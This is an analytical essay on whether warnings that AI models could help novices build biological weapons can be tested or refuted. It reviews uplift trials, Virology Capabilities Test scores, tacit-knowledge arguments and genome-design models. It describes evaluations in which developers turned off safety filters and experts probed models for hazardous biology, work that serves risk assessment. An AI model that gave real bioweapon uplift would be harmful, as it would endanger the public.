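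The complaint about dates doesn't apply to every early warning. *Propaganda or Science* quotes a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said the risks might materialize in two to three years, "rather than five or more." Other warnings are less specific. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that language models "could soon drastically lower" the informational barriers to an attack, and cites assessments that they are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a news brief from OODA Loop, describes AI companies as hurrying to prepare for later models that "could help users create novel viruses" or biological weapons. "Soon" sets no deadline and "could" gives no probability, so a warning that uses both is compatible with almost anything that happens over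 the next several years. Assessors could check the claim that models are "on the cusp," but only if they first agreed how long models could remain there before the claim counted as wrong.

A separate complaint is that speakers switch between present and future models. 1a3orn argued that Seger and colleagues made factual claims about models that might be indefinitely far away, but recommended policies for action soon or immediately. In the footnote, they declined to make predictions about the next generation of models, but elsewhere they called it "prudent to assume" that this generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. They also proposed specific work for existing agencies, such as guidance from the US standards institute NIST on when a model is safe to publish. 1a3orn thought nobody would write such detailed recommendations about a distant possibility.

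The two passages are strictly consistent, because people can prudently assume something without predicting it, just as households insure against fires they don't expect. But insurers can estimate how often houses burn, whereas a reader of Seger and colleagues could not tell what evidence would make the assumption unnecessary. A commenter who defended the paper pointed out that it concerned "highly capable" models, which excluded those available at the time, but regretted that the definition appeared only on page 6.

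Others in the thread saw the same switching in public debate. One complained of "rhetorical equivocation" and said that one of the hackathon paper's authors had seemed to assert that same week that the release of Llama-2 had harmed everyone on Earth. A member of the AI safety community replied that they had been one of the main people who objected to that remark. Another commenter made the opposite complaint, that supporters of open models kept pretending the warnings were about current systems when "[n]obody serious is claiming this."

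That was a fair defense of many people in 2023, but it was out of date two years later. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons." Their claim may be wrong, but it is falsifiable because they named a class of models that other researchers can obtain and test.

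Warnings about future models are also easy to make more specific, which gives people a definite threshold and test to dispute. One commenter in 2023 suggested letting developers publish models up to about the level of GPT-4 with little trouble. For models at about the level of GPT-5, developers would have to show a regulator that dangerous scientific material was absent from the model, not just that they had trained the model to withhold it. The commenter also sketched an automated test, in which examiners would give a model the opening pages of sensitive documents and check that it could not accurately continue them.

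### Evidence that could only confirm

1a3orn's most serious accusation concerned the design of the research. Many of the citations led back to a single exercise, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology*, in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No group used an ordinary search engine, and according to *Propaganda or Science*, the paper never discussed how much of this information an untrained person could find online. Seger and colleagues cited it twice, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it to support the claim that AI would increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism. The Llama-2 hackathon then repeated the omission. 1a3orn argued that a study can be evidence for a conclusion only if it could also have produced evidence against it.

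The principle is right, but 1a3orn applied it too harshly. Both exercises could have gone against the expectations of the people who ran them. If the chatbots had produced only nonsense, that would have been good evidence that those models were harmless, even without a control group. A control group is needed to show that a model adds danger. The fault lay mostly in how people read the results. Other writers cited the student exercise as evidence of added danger, and the hackathon team drew a conclusion about future models from participants who had not obtained all the necessary information.

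1a3orn also objected to a change in the hackathon paper. The team had trained its altered version of Llama-2 on published virology papers, and critics said that any dangerous information might have come from those papers and not from Llama-2 itself. In the revised version, the team stated that the model had learned essentially nothing from this training. 1a3orn could find no experiment that supported the statement. 1a3orn added that the statement, if true, was evidence that nobody could easily restore virology knowledge to a model whose developer had left it out, and that such models would be safe to publish, a policy the team's opponents supported.

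To show that the argument about convenience proved too much, 1a3orn imagined a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020. The essay replaces language models with Google search in the hackathon team's passage about how the models simplify complex subjects. The passage reads just as well, yet few people would conclude that governments should ban search engines.

Commenters answered that convenience matters. One warned 1a3orn not to neglect trivial inconveniences, since people often give up when a task is slightly annoying. Another compared the difference to programming, where someone could spend hours learning online how to build a web application or just ask ChatGPT to build it. These replies show that the parody doesn't refute the argument. Search engines may well have made some kinds of harm slightly easier, and societies accepted that because the benefits were much larger. The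 important question is how large a language model's effect is, and neither the original passage nor the parody helps anyone estimate it.

One commenter in the thread cited the hackathon study to defend temporary regulation, and another replied that the study provided no evidence of increased risk. A third defined evidence for a claim as an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the first commenter agreed to use the word that way. Weak evidence still counts under this definition, but if a chatbot's success in a test is evidence of the danger, its failure in the same test must be at least slight evidence against it. The first commenter expected "with high probability" that better studies would confirm the danger, so they should change their mind more than most if those studies find nothing. "What null results on current models show" works out how much.

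1a3orn offered two explanations for the pattern, both involving Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had funded many of the organizations involved. Its grants included about $1.4 million for SecureBio and at least $5 million for the institute that published the paper by Seger and colleagues. In the first explanation, Open Philanthropy had paid for honest experiments that happened to lack control groups. In the second, it had got the citations it wanted to support a ban on open models. A researcher who had spent 18 months at an organization with the same funder replied that they could recall only one project the funder had requested. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy also funded the institute where a researcher had written a paper that 1a3orn cited approvingly. That paper argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a bioweapon. Shared funding is a reason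 to look closely at the studies, but it cannot show which explanation is right.

Another participant suggested a simpler explanation, that the people involved may have already believed, from general reasoning, that capable AI would help with bioweapons as it helps with most things, and ran early experiments to prepare for testing later models. If so, no result from a 2023 model could have changed their minds, because their belief did not depend on one. This position is defensible, but anyone who holds it should publish the reasoning and not present the experiment as its basis.

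### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

1a3orn thought the best evidence in the chain was Anthropic's, and that nobody outside the company could see it. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from Anthropic's models. The company reported that the models could probably speed up a malicious user compared with the internet alone, and that this effect was likely small but growing fairly fast. To judge this, according to *Propaganda or Science*, a reader would need to know how small the effect was, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online, and whether the effect would disappear if the user had textbooks or journal subscriptions. 1a3orn accepted that the statement was "more than zero evidence" but did not think it was enough to base policy on.

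Popper thought that scientists should present a claim so that anyone who has learned the relevant technique can test it. Anthropic's claim was falsifiable in the logical sense, because its models might have turned out to give no advantage over the internet. But only people with access to the data could have found that out.

A SecureBio employee replied that some researchers withhold evidence, such as a realistic account of how a non-expert could obtain a pandemic virus, because they consider it an information hazard. The employee thought outsiders could not understand the field without recognizing that its members had been convinced partly by things they could not share. The employee also acknowledged that a person who has misunderstood a secret example "is still wrong," and that secrecy makes it harder for others to point out the mistake.

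1a3orn accepted that some secrecy was unavoidable and asked for more openness about everything else. In 1a3orn's view, an organization that wants laws based on secret information should make the rest of its reasoning easy to follow, and that reasoning should "offer ways for itself to be falsified." The organization should invite trusted people who disagree to work on joint studies, and pay them for their time. Before proposing any policy, it should explain its whole model of the risk and state what would count as evidence that language models do not add to that risk.

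The SecureBio employee liked this approach but denied that laws based on secret information were extraordinary, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets often depend on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter replied by citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and predicted that convenient secret evidence would always appear when powerful people wanted it. The claim about Iraq was specific enough for inspectors to check, and they found no stockpiles, but they reported this only after the invasion. The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that secret evidence is most troubling when it supports an action that is hard to reverse, and less so when a government can end the action once the evidence fails.

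Much of the useful information here need not be secret. The employee's policy argument had four steps: unprotected models will soon be dangerous, safeguards can make them safe, users can remove the safeguards from published models, and legal liability would make developers more careful. As far as the employee knew, only the first step depended on hazardous information. For that step, researchers could publish how many people were in each group, how many finished the tasks and how the groups differed, while withholding what the model told them. Readers would learn the size of the effect but not how to reproduce it. Researchers might have to keep the tasks private, in which case outside reviewers who doubt the warnings would need to see them.

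### Warnings that people score instead of refute

Many respectable warnings would fail a strict demand for falsifiability. If an engineer estimates that a river has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, ten years without a flood don't refute the estimate, because that would happen about 90 percent of the time if the estimate were right. People judge such estimates by their record over many cases.

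The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a model will pass a given test by 2028, and another gives 90 percent. If no model passes, they score 0.09 and 0.81. If one does, they score 0.49 and 0.01. Neither result refutes either forecaster, but someone who is repeatedly overconfident will build up a poor record. A forecaster who writes only that a model "could" pass cannot be scored, because the forecast gives no probability.

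This reply works for warnings that include a probability and a date, but not for the undated ones that provoked the charge. It also works poorly for the event people fear most, a pandemic started by terrorists, because there is no record comparable to the hundreds of rivers on which engineers can check flood estimates. Forecasters can build a record more quickly on earlier events, such as benchmark results and the outcomes of trials.

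*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, the institute behind the paper by Seger and colleagues, shows how someone might connect those earlier events to the final harm. It uses a six-parameter model that divides bioterrorism into separate stages, and estimates how the risk would change if AI systems reached certain capability thresholds. One threshold is an "AI Ops Coach," a system that helps to plan and carry out a complex attack. The estimates draw on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a survey of forecasters and interviews with experts. A critic who thinks the total is too high can then say which stage is wrong and look for evidence about it. But if evidence forces one parameter down, a determined defender can raise another to keep the total the same. Readers can catch this only if the original values are on record.

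The hackathon team wanted developers to be liable for catastrophes involving their models and to carry insurance against them, but did not propose a ban on open models. One commenter liked the idea because insurance would be expensive if the danger was real and cheap if it was not. Insurers would have a financial reason to get the probability right, since they would lose money by pricing the risk badly, whereas someone who issues a vague warning loses nothing. 1a3orn expected the requirement to act as a ban, and thought that the same rule in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software. Insurers also tend to charge more when they have no past losses to study, so a high price could reflect ignorance as much as danger.

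### Later uses of the charge

The word "unfalsifiable" appears more openly in the wider argument about AI catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They object that the book is not filled with evidence for its title, as a reader would expect. A commenter on a repost of the essay replied that it was a mistake to insist that only empirical evidence counts.

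In both disputes, critics ask what the people giving the warnings expect to see, before the disaster, that their opponents don't. The two sides may expect the same results from weak models. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous in five years and someone who thinks it never will be can both predict that this year's chatbot will fail a hard test, so the failure doesn't show which of them is right.

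"If anyone builds it, everyone dies", however, is a universal claim, so a single superhuman AI that left people alive would refute it. But building one to test the claim would risk killing everyone. The bioweapon warning is logically weaker but much easier to study, because researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with harmless tasks, long before any attack. People who warn about bioweapons therefore have less excuse for leaving their claims untested.

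### Whether skeptics' claims can be refuted

Skeptics also make claims about the future, and some are just as hard to refute. The mildest is that AI does not pose a biological threat yet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the literature to see whether the available evidence justified the attention and money going to biological risks from AI. As quoted in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, it concluded that current language models and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk." The post contrasts this with April 2025, when OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks.

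OpenAI's change of view did not refute the review, which covered earlier models, and "approaching" was itself a prediction. But a skeptic who answers this way is using the future-models defense in reverse, by arguing that the old conclusion stands because the new evidence concerns different models. A person could say "not yet" about each generation without ever admitting a mistake. Still, the skeptic's "not yet" covers only models that exist when the claim is made, so testers with access to them can check it right away, which they cannot do with a claim about models that nobody has built.

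The claim that tacit knowledge will always be the obstacle is bolder than the undated warning and, by Popper's standard, better. It is universal, so one novice who succeeded with a chatbot's help would refute it. But that would require the novice to build a pandemic weapon. Researchers can offer only harmless substitutes, and a skeptic can reject each of them as easier than the real thing. In practice, then, the claim can be as hard to refute as the warning.

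The claim that some obstacle will remain is harder still to test. 1a3orn's list of what might block an attacker besides missing knowledge includes access to synthetic DNA, growing a large quantity of the material and the need for a certain kind of test, and it ends with "something else entirely." A trial can show that AI removes one obstacle, but not that no other exists. 1a3orn raised the possibility as something that people who want restrictions should address, which is fair, since they are the ones asking for a change in the law. But a skeptic who asserts that another obstacle will stop attackers should name it.

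Several people in the thread did name one, and their claims have different consequences. One suggested that manufacturing might be the hardest part. If so, novices with perfect instructions should still fail at the physical work. A commenter with a molecular biology degree thought that anyone able to follow a model's complicated instructions could find the same information elsewhere. In that case, a trial should find little difference between novices with a model and novices with the internet. A third doubted the motive: "I bet people still won't be doing it." No uplift trial could test that, because it concerns what people choose to do, not what they can do. Someone who moves from the first claim to the second and then to the third as evidence comes in is doing what critics accuse the warners of doing.

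Skeptics also rely on future models when they describe the benefits of open AI. 1a3orn argued that if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters. One of the hackathon paper's authors objected that no open model of the time could do much to cure cancer. If 1a3orn could count the benefits of future models, the same reasoning would allow others to count their harms. 1a3orn answered "Fair point" when another commenter argued that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help with bioterrorism as well.

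Forecasts about regulation can be just as hard to refute. In November 2023 a commenter worried about overregulation thought it "quite possible" that open models more capable than GPT-4 would be banned within two years because of biological risk. Two years later the United States had no such ban. That did not prove the commenter wrong, because something "quite possible" may not happen. A warning that AI "could soon" help terrorists is hard to refute for the same reason.

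The trial in the rewritten claim could test both sides' predictions at once. A defender of the warnings would predict a gap of at least 20 percentage points between novices with the model and novices with the internet. A skeptic who believes that tacit knowledge is the obstacle would predict almost no gap. With 200 people in each group, a gap of 2 points would count heavily against the defender, and a gap of 22 points would count heavily against the skeptic. They would have to agree on the tasks before the trial began, and a skeptic who thought the tasks too easy could propose harder ones then.

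## Inferring future danger from capability trends

When critics ask why future models would be dangerous, defenders of the warnings mostly point to rising scores on biology tests. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew this inference when they signed an open letter asking the US government for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They described AI as "improving rapidly" and saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers between bad actors and biological weapons "will meaningfully erode," as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

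Inferring future danger from rising test scores assumes that scores will keep rising and that the tests measure whatever now stops people from making weapons. By late 2026 there was good evidence for the first assumption, so most of the remaining dispute is about the second.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, focused on troubleshooting virology experiments, and many include images. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both legitimate and harmful research, left out overtly hazardous material, and tried to write questions whose answers can't be found online. In the recommended format, each question lists several statements, and to get any credit, the person or model taking the test must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

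To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists test questions only from the areas in which they considered themselves expert, and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test in 2025 and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

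The scoring rule exaggerates differences in ability. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get the whole question right only 22 percent of the time. Accuracy of 85 percent on each statement would give a score of 44 percent, and accuracy of about 91 percent would give 61 percent. Real questions vary in length and people's errors tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration. But a model with twice the experts' score may be only moderately better at judging each statement.

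Later models scored higher. In April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who took the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The later scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 2025 | 22.1% |
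| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

For the 2026 tests, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without those filters, and the public would get less help from the released versions.

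### Whether scores will keep rising

OpenAI's best score rose by about 17 points in the 19 months between the releases of o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. About nine of those points came in the last seven months, so progress had not slowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published 2025 results on biology questions and laboratory protocols that show a similar trend.

On other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra answered questions about dangerous human pathogens slightly better than its predecessors but did worse on general molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio describes these changes as mixed, not a "distinct step change." Small differences may also reflect how the testers ran the test. SecureBio's April report lists a score of 53.2 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on its test of specialized knowledge, but its later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol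 implies about 59 percent for GPT-5.5. A three-point gain between models is therefore weak evidence of progress, although a 17-point gain is hard to explain by differences in testing.

Models might also learn to exploit shortcuts in the questions. In 2026, SecureBio released a revised VCT that makes shortcuts harder to exploit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both the original and the revised version, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its score.

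Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions in the revised test that need no images. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4 percent, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent. Human experts scored 21.1 percent. The best closed model in April had scored 52 percent on the full original test. If the two sets of questions are about equally hard for models, open models trail closed ones by only months. That would leave governments little time to use closed models as an early warning.

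VCT scores will have to level off, because no score can exceed 100 percent and experts disagree about some of the hardest questions. A plateau at that point would reflect the limits of the test, and the models could still be improving.

The first step of the inference also matters less than it did in 2023. If a high VCT score were enough to make a model dangerous, models would have been dangerous by early 2026, when they began to outscore every virologist who had taken the test, and nobody would need to extrapolate. People who still place the danger in the future must think models lack something the VCT does not measure, and they should say what it is and how quickly models are gaining it.

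### What developers' tests measure

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed what eight AI companies had reported about their biology tests. Public benchmarks were the most common kind of test, making up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no information about whether they ran such tests.

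Models had already reached expert level on most of the benchmarks, but these results were less informative than they might seem. One widely used set tests hazardous knowledge with what Ho and Berg considered science-quiz questions. Another tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought the VCT was much more informative because it tests practical know-how that people need to work with viruses.

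They concluded that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous." Someone who cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to fix it, but someone who can explain it may still lack the necessary equipment or manual skill. As models improved, the benchmarks therefore lost most of their value as reassurance without becoming good evidence of danger.

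Companies also ran tests that could have been more informative, but outsiders could not interpret them. In one trial of text-based planning, Anthropic defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over people using the internet, who scored 25 percent. Ho and Berg pointed out that this seems to require 125 percent, and that Anthropic had not published the scale. They accepted that some details might be hazardous to publish but doubted that this explained all the omissions.

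Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule the danger out. These conclusions are compatible only if one accepts that a company should act before it has positive evidence.

Some newer tests cover more of what researchers do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, recovering from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI stated that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning results, so it could not say in advance which scores would count for or against the warnings.

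In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science used open-ended prompts to test whether a version of the model without safeguards could come up with new biological threats. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel scenarios. The same model had the highest VCT score of any OpenAI model. Troubleshooting and inventing new threats are evidently separate abilities, so a rise in one does not guarantee a rise in the other.

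### The case that other obstacles remain

The skeptics' main objection to the second step is that answering questions about virology is a small part of making a weapon. An attacker would also need hands-on skill, suitable materials, and ways to produce enough of the agent and deliver it. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale and the computational biologist Claus Wilke are among the scientists who make this argument, along with Lentzos and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* adds that harm "cannot materialize" until someone has physically tested and released something, and that researchers lacked a detailed account of how better access to information would affect the later stages.

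Ho and Berg report similar objections from virologists, who say the laboratories an attacker would need are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed." They also quote a critic, Norwood, who describes the move from design to the physical world as "a significant pinch point," because designers cannot avoid repeated real-world testing. Written benchmarks barely measure whether an attacker could overcome these obstacles.

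The objection limits how much AI could matter, but it does not make rising scores irrelevant. Let k be the chance that an attacker gets the knowledge right, and r the chance that the same attacker gets past everything else. If the two are independent, the chance of success is

P = k × r.

If a chatbot raises k from 0.2 to 0.8, P quadruples for any r above zero. But if r is one in 1,000, P rises only from 0.02 percent to 0.08 percent. A skeptic who says that other obstacles remain is arguing that r is low, and therefore that the absolute increase in risk is small. To show that AI makes no difference, the skeptic would have to argue that r is practically zero or that k was already close to 1.

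*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced one of the question sets that Ho and Berg reviewed, gives two more answers to the objection. First, laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories might shrink the other obstacles, which would raise r too. Second, some knowledge helps people overcome obstacles that look purely physical, such as getting equipment, so k and r are not independent and a model that raised k would also raise r. Both points are plausible, but they are further predictions, and a VCT score provides no evidence for either.

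The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that AI systems match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks. But it finds "substantial uncertainty" about how this affects real risk, because of the material barriers and because uplift studies are hard to run.

### Two attacks on the tacit-knowledge barrier

The RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey rejected the assumption that making a biological weapon depends on know-how that nobody can write down. They drew on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and on past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, to derive a list of "elements of success" for technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They then held long dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave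 accurate guidance for producing a known virus. They concluded that existing models could guide a motivated user.

Their argument differs from the future-models defense because they deny that current models add little. They are right that some skeptics treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier without considering which parts of it could be put into words. But the evidence is much weaker than the conclusion. Two experts judged the text, but no novice tried to follow it, so the dialogues show that the models can produce good instructions but not whether instructions are enough. There was also no comparison with what the same user could have found online. The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes master difficult chemistry from written sources, but biological agents pose problems that chemical explosives don't, because they can grow, mutate or die in storage. Aum Shinrikyo,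 which had money and trained staff but still failed with biological agents, is at least as relevant.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure or recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so the difficulty of learning the others doesn't prevent misuse.

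To show that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that an isolated person with bad intentions would learn it quickly, because most of the people cited had teachers, equipment and colleagues to ask. Readers also cannot easily check the claim about the simplest route, because a full account of that route would be an information hazard.

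Even if Jia and colleagues are right, they have not shown that AI raises the risk, and they leave that question for a later article. If a beginner can learn the necessary skills in a few weeks from public resources, a chatbot would add little. It might save time, but the barrier was already low before chatbots existed, and something else, such as a lack of motive, would have to explain why biological attacks are rare.

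The argument is also hard to reconcile with the VCT, which focuses on troubleshooting. If the simplest route needs only basic skills, high VCT scores measure an ability that an attacker on that route hardly needs. If the route needs troubleshooting, the scores matter more, but the barrier for novices without AI is higher than the article suggests.

A position close to one raised in the 2023 hackathon debate makes sense of both. Beginners may learn the manual techniques quickly but get stuck when an experiment fails, and a model that scores well on the VCT could stand in for the experienced colleague they lack. If so, a chatbot should make little difference on short, simple tasks and a larger difference on long projects where things go wrong. Researchers can test this prediction.

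Trained biologists may gain more from AI models than novices do. SecureBio's scientists found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses, though they still had to supply judgment that the model lacked. SecureBio based this on its staff's experience with the model and had no control group. If the finding holds up, the strongest inference from rising scores would be about trained biologists, and trials of novices would be the wrong way to test it.

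### Observations that would count against each side

A single trial cannot test whether danger rises with scores. Researchers would need to repeat the same hands-on trial with several generations of models, such as ones that scored 40, 50 and 60 percent on the VCT, each time comparing novices who had the model with novices who had only the internet. If the gap between the two groups stayed the same while scores rose, that would be strong evidence that the VCT does not measure what holds novices back. If the gap widened with each generation, skeptics could no longer dismiss the scores. The 2026 novice study, covered in "What null results on current models show," provides one point in such a series.

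Several narrower observations would also count:

- **Against Brent and McKelvey:** People who follow a model's accurate instructions for a harmless organism fail as often as people who use published protocols.
- **Against Jia and colleagues:** Most untrained volunteers, working alone with public resources, still cannot do basic laboratory work after several months. Nobody needs an AI model to test this.
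- **Against skeptics who stress hands-on skill:** Novices with a model complete a long series of linked, harmless tasks much more often than novices with the internet, including the steps where experiments fail and they have to work out why.
- **Against skeptics who stress materials or equipment:** Investigators working under legal supervision find that people with no institutional backing can routinely get what they need.

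No ethical trial could test the delivery of a bioweapon or its production at a harmful scale. A skeptic's case that relies entirely on those two obstacles is therefore nearly as hard to refute as an undated warning. The skeptic may be right, since past state and terrorist programs struggled with both. But the evidence would have to come from history, and the skeptic should specify whether AI could ever help with these stages and what they would accept as a sign of that help.

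### Biological design tools as a separate trend

The VCT measures chatbots, so it provides almost no information about biological design tools, which have no equally simple score. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found developers released almost as many AI-enabled biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. That shows growing interest, but most of the tools have nothing to do with weapons, and a count does not measure what they can do.

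Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 1 and Evo 2 are genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the researchers made about 300 of the designs and that 16, or about 5 percent, became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*.

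The result weakens one skeptical claim. Lentzos and colleagues consider the unpredictability of living organisms the hard part of weapons work, but here a model generated whole genomes that worked often enough to be useful. A year or two earlier, a skeptic could reasonably have said that no AI system had designed a complete virus.

The experiment shows much less about viruses that infect people. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from its training data, and Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* notes that the model did poorly on proteins from human viruses. A 5 percent success rate was acceptable because the researchers could make hundreds of candidates and test them quickly and safely on bacteria. Nobody could easily test hundreds of designs for how they spread among people, so a designer of human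 viruses would face the problem of repeated testing that Norwood describes. A skilled team with a good laboratory ran the experiment, so it is evidence about what experts can achieve with AI, not novices.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers chatbots less important than specialized models. In *Science* in February 2026, more than 100 researchers wrote that consumer chatbots could not design pathogens, but that future models trained on sensitive virology data could make misuse easier, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). They proposed that governments restrict access to a narrow set of new pathogen data, much as governments restrict access to health records. One of the researchers, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, said that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends" and gave this as a reason to prepare for the worst cases. The difficulty of prediction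 is also a reason to distrust anyone who extrapolates confidently from the Evo result, whether they foresee danger or safety.

The *Science* proposal is a future-models defense that depends on a condition, which is that models would become dangerous if trained on particular data. Evo 2's weakness on human viruses fits this claim. A study described by Chan and colleagues found that filtering one model's training data does not stop other people from adding the data later, which is why the proposal is to control the data itself. The argument would fail if models without the data performed just as well, or if adding the data did not improve them.

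### Whether the move to design tools shifts the goalposts

In 2023, before most of the chatbot trials, Sandbrink distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, such as genome models, and expected the two to create different dangers. A critic who hears for years that chatbots will help terrorists, and then hears that the real worry is genome models, may suspect that the warning will change again whenever someone tests it. That suspicion is fair in some cases, but it doesn't apply to researchers who warned about design tools from the start.

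The two warnings also call for different policies. The warning about chatbots calls for safeguards on general-purpose models, while the warning about design tools calls for rules about access to biological data. Because the warnings concern different users and tools, a person who predicted in 2023 that chatbots would let novices make weapons cannot count the Evo result as a success, and a skeptic who was right about early chatbots cannot use that record to dismiss the design tools.

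A speaker who changes a warning should say whether the old one still holds. "I now think chatbots matter less than I claimed, and here is what I expect of design tools by 2029" is a correction, and the speaker should then give less support to restrictions on chatbots. A speaker who brings up genome models only to avoid addressing disappointing results from a chatbot trial, and keeps asking for the same restrictions, is moving the goalposts.

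General-purpose models are beginning to operate biological design tools for their users, as Sandbrink expected, so the separation between the two may not last. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and the rebuilt versions recovered an average of 82 percent of the originals' performance. In a protein-design exercise, the model refused the highest-level planning but outperformed all earlier models on every step it attempted. A novice with such a model might eventually run design tools that now require a specialist. The physical obstacles that skeptics cite would remain, because the novice would still have to make and test the designs.

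## What null results on current models show

A null result in these trials means that people who had an AI model and people who did not showed no statistically significant difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A small trial can easily miss a large effect, so a null result does not show that the two groups are equal. The published trials are small enough for this to matter, and both sides of the bioweapon debate sometimes forget it.

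### Written plans in 2024

In a 2024 exercise, the RAND Corporation asked 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models to plan a biological attack on paper. They worked in groups, each randomly assigned either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. The plans from groups with a model did not score significantly higher. Because there were fewer plans than participants, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

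OpenAI recruited 100 people for its study of GPT-4 the same year, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. It also reported no statistically significant uplift. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, so it held each comparison to a stricter standard to reduce the risk of finding a significant result by chance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this correction was too severe and had masked a real gain among the experts.

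When a researcher makes ten comparisons, a common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by ten, so a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.5 percent of the time. A difference that chance would produce 2 percent of the time would be significant if it were the only comparison, but not if it were one of ten. Researchers can avoid most disputes over this correction by choosing a single main outcome before they see any data.

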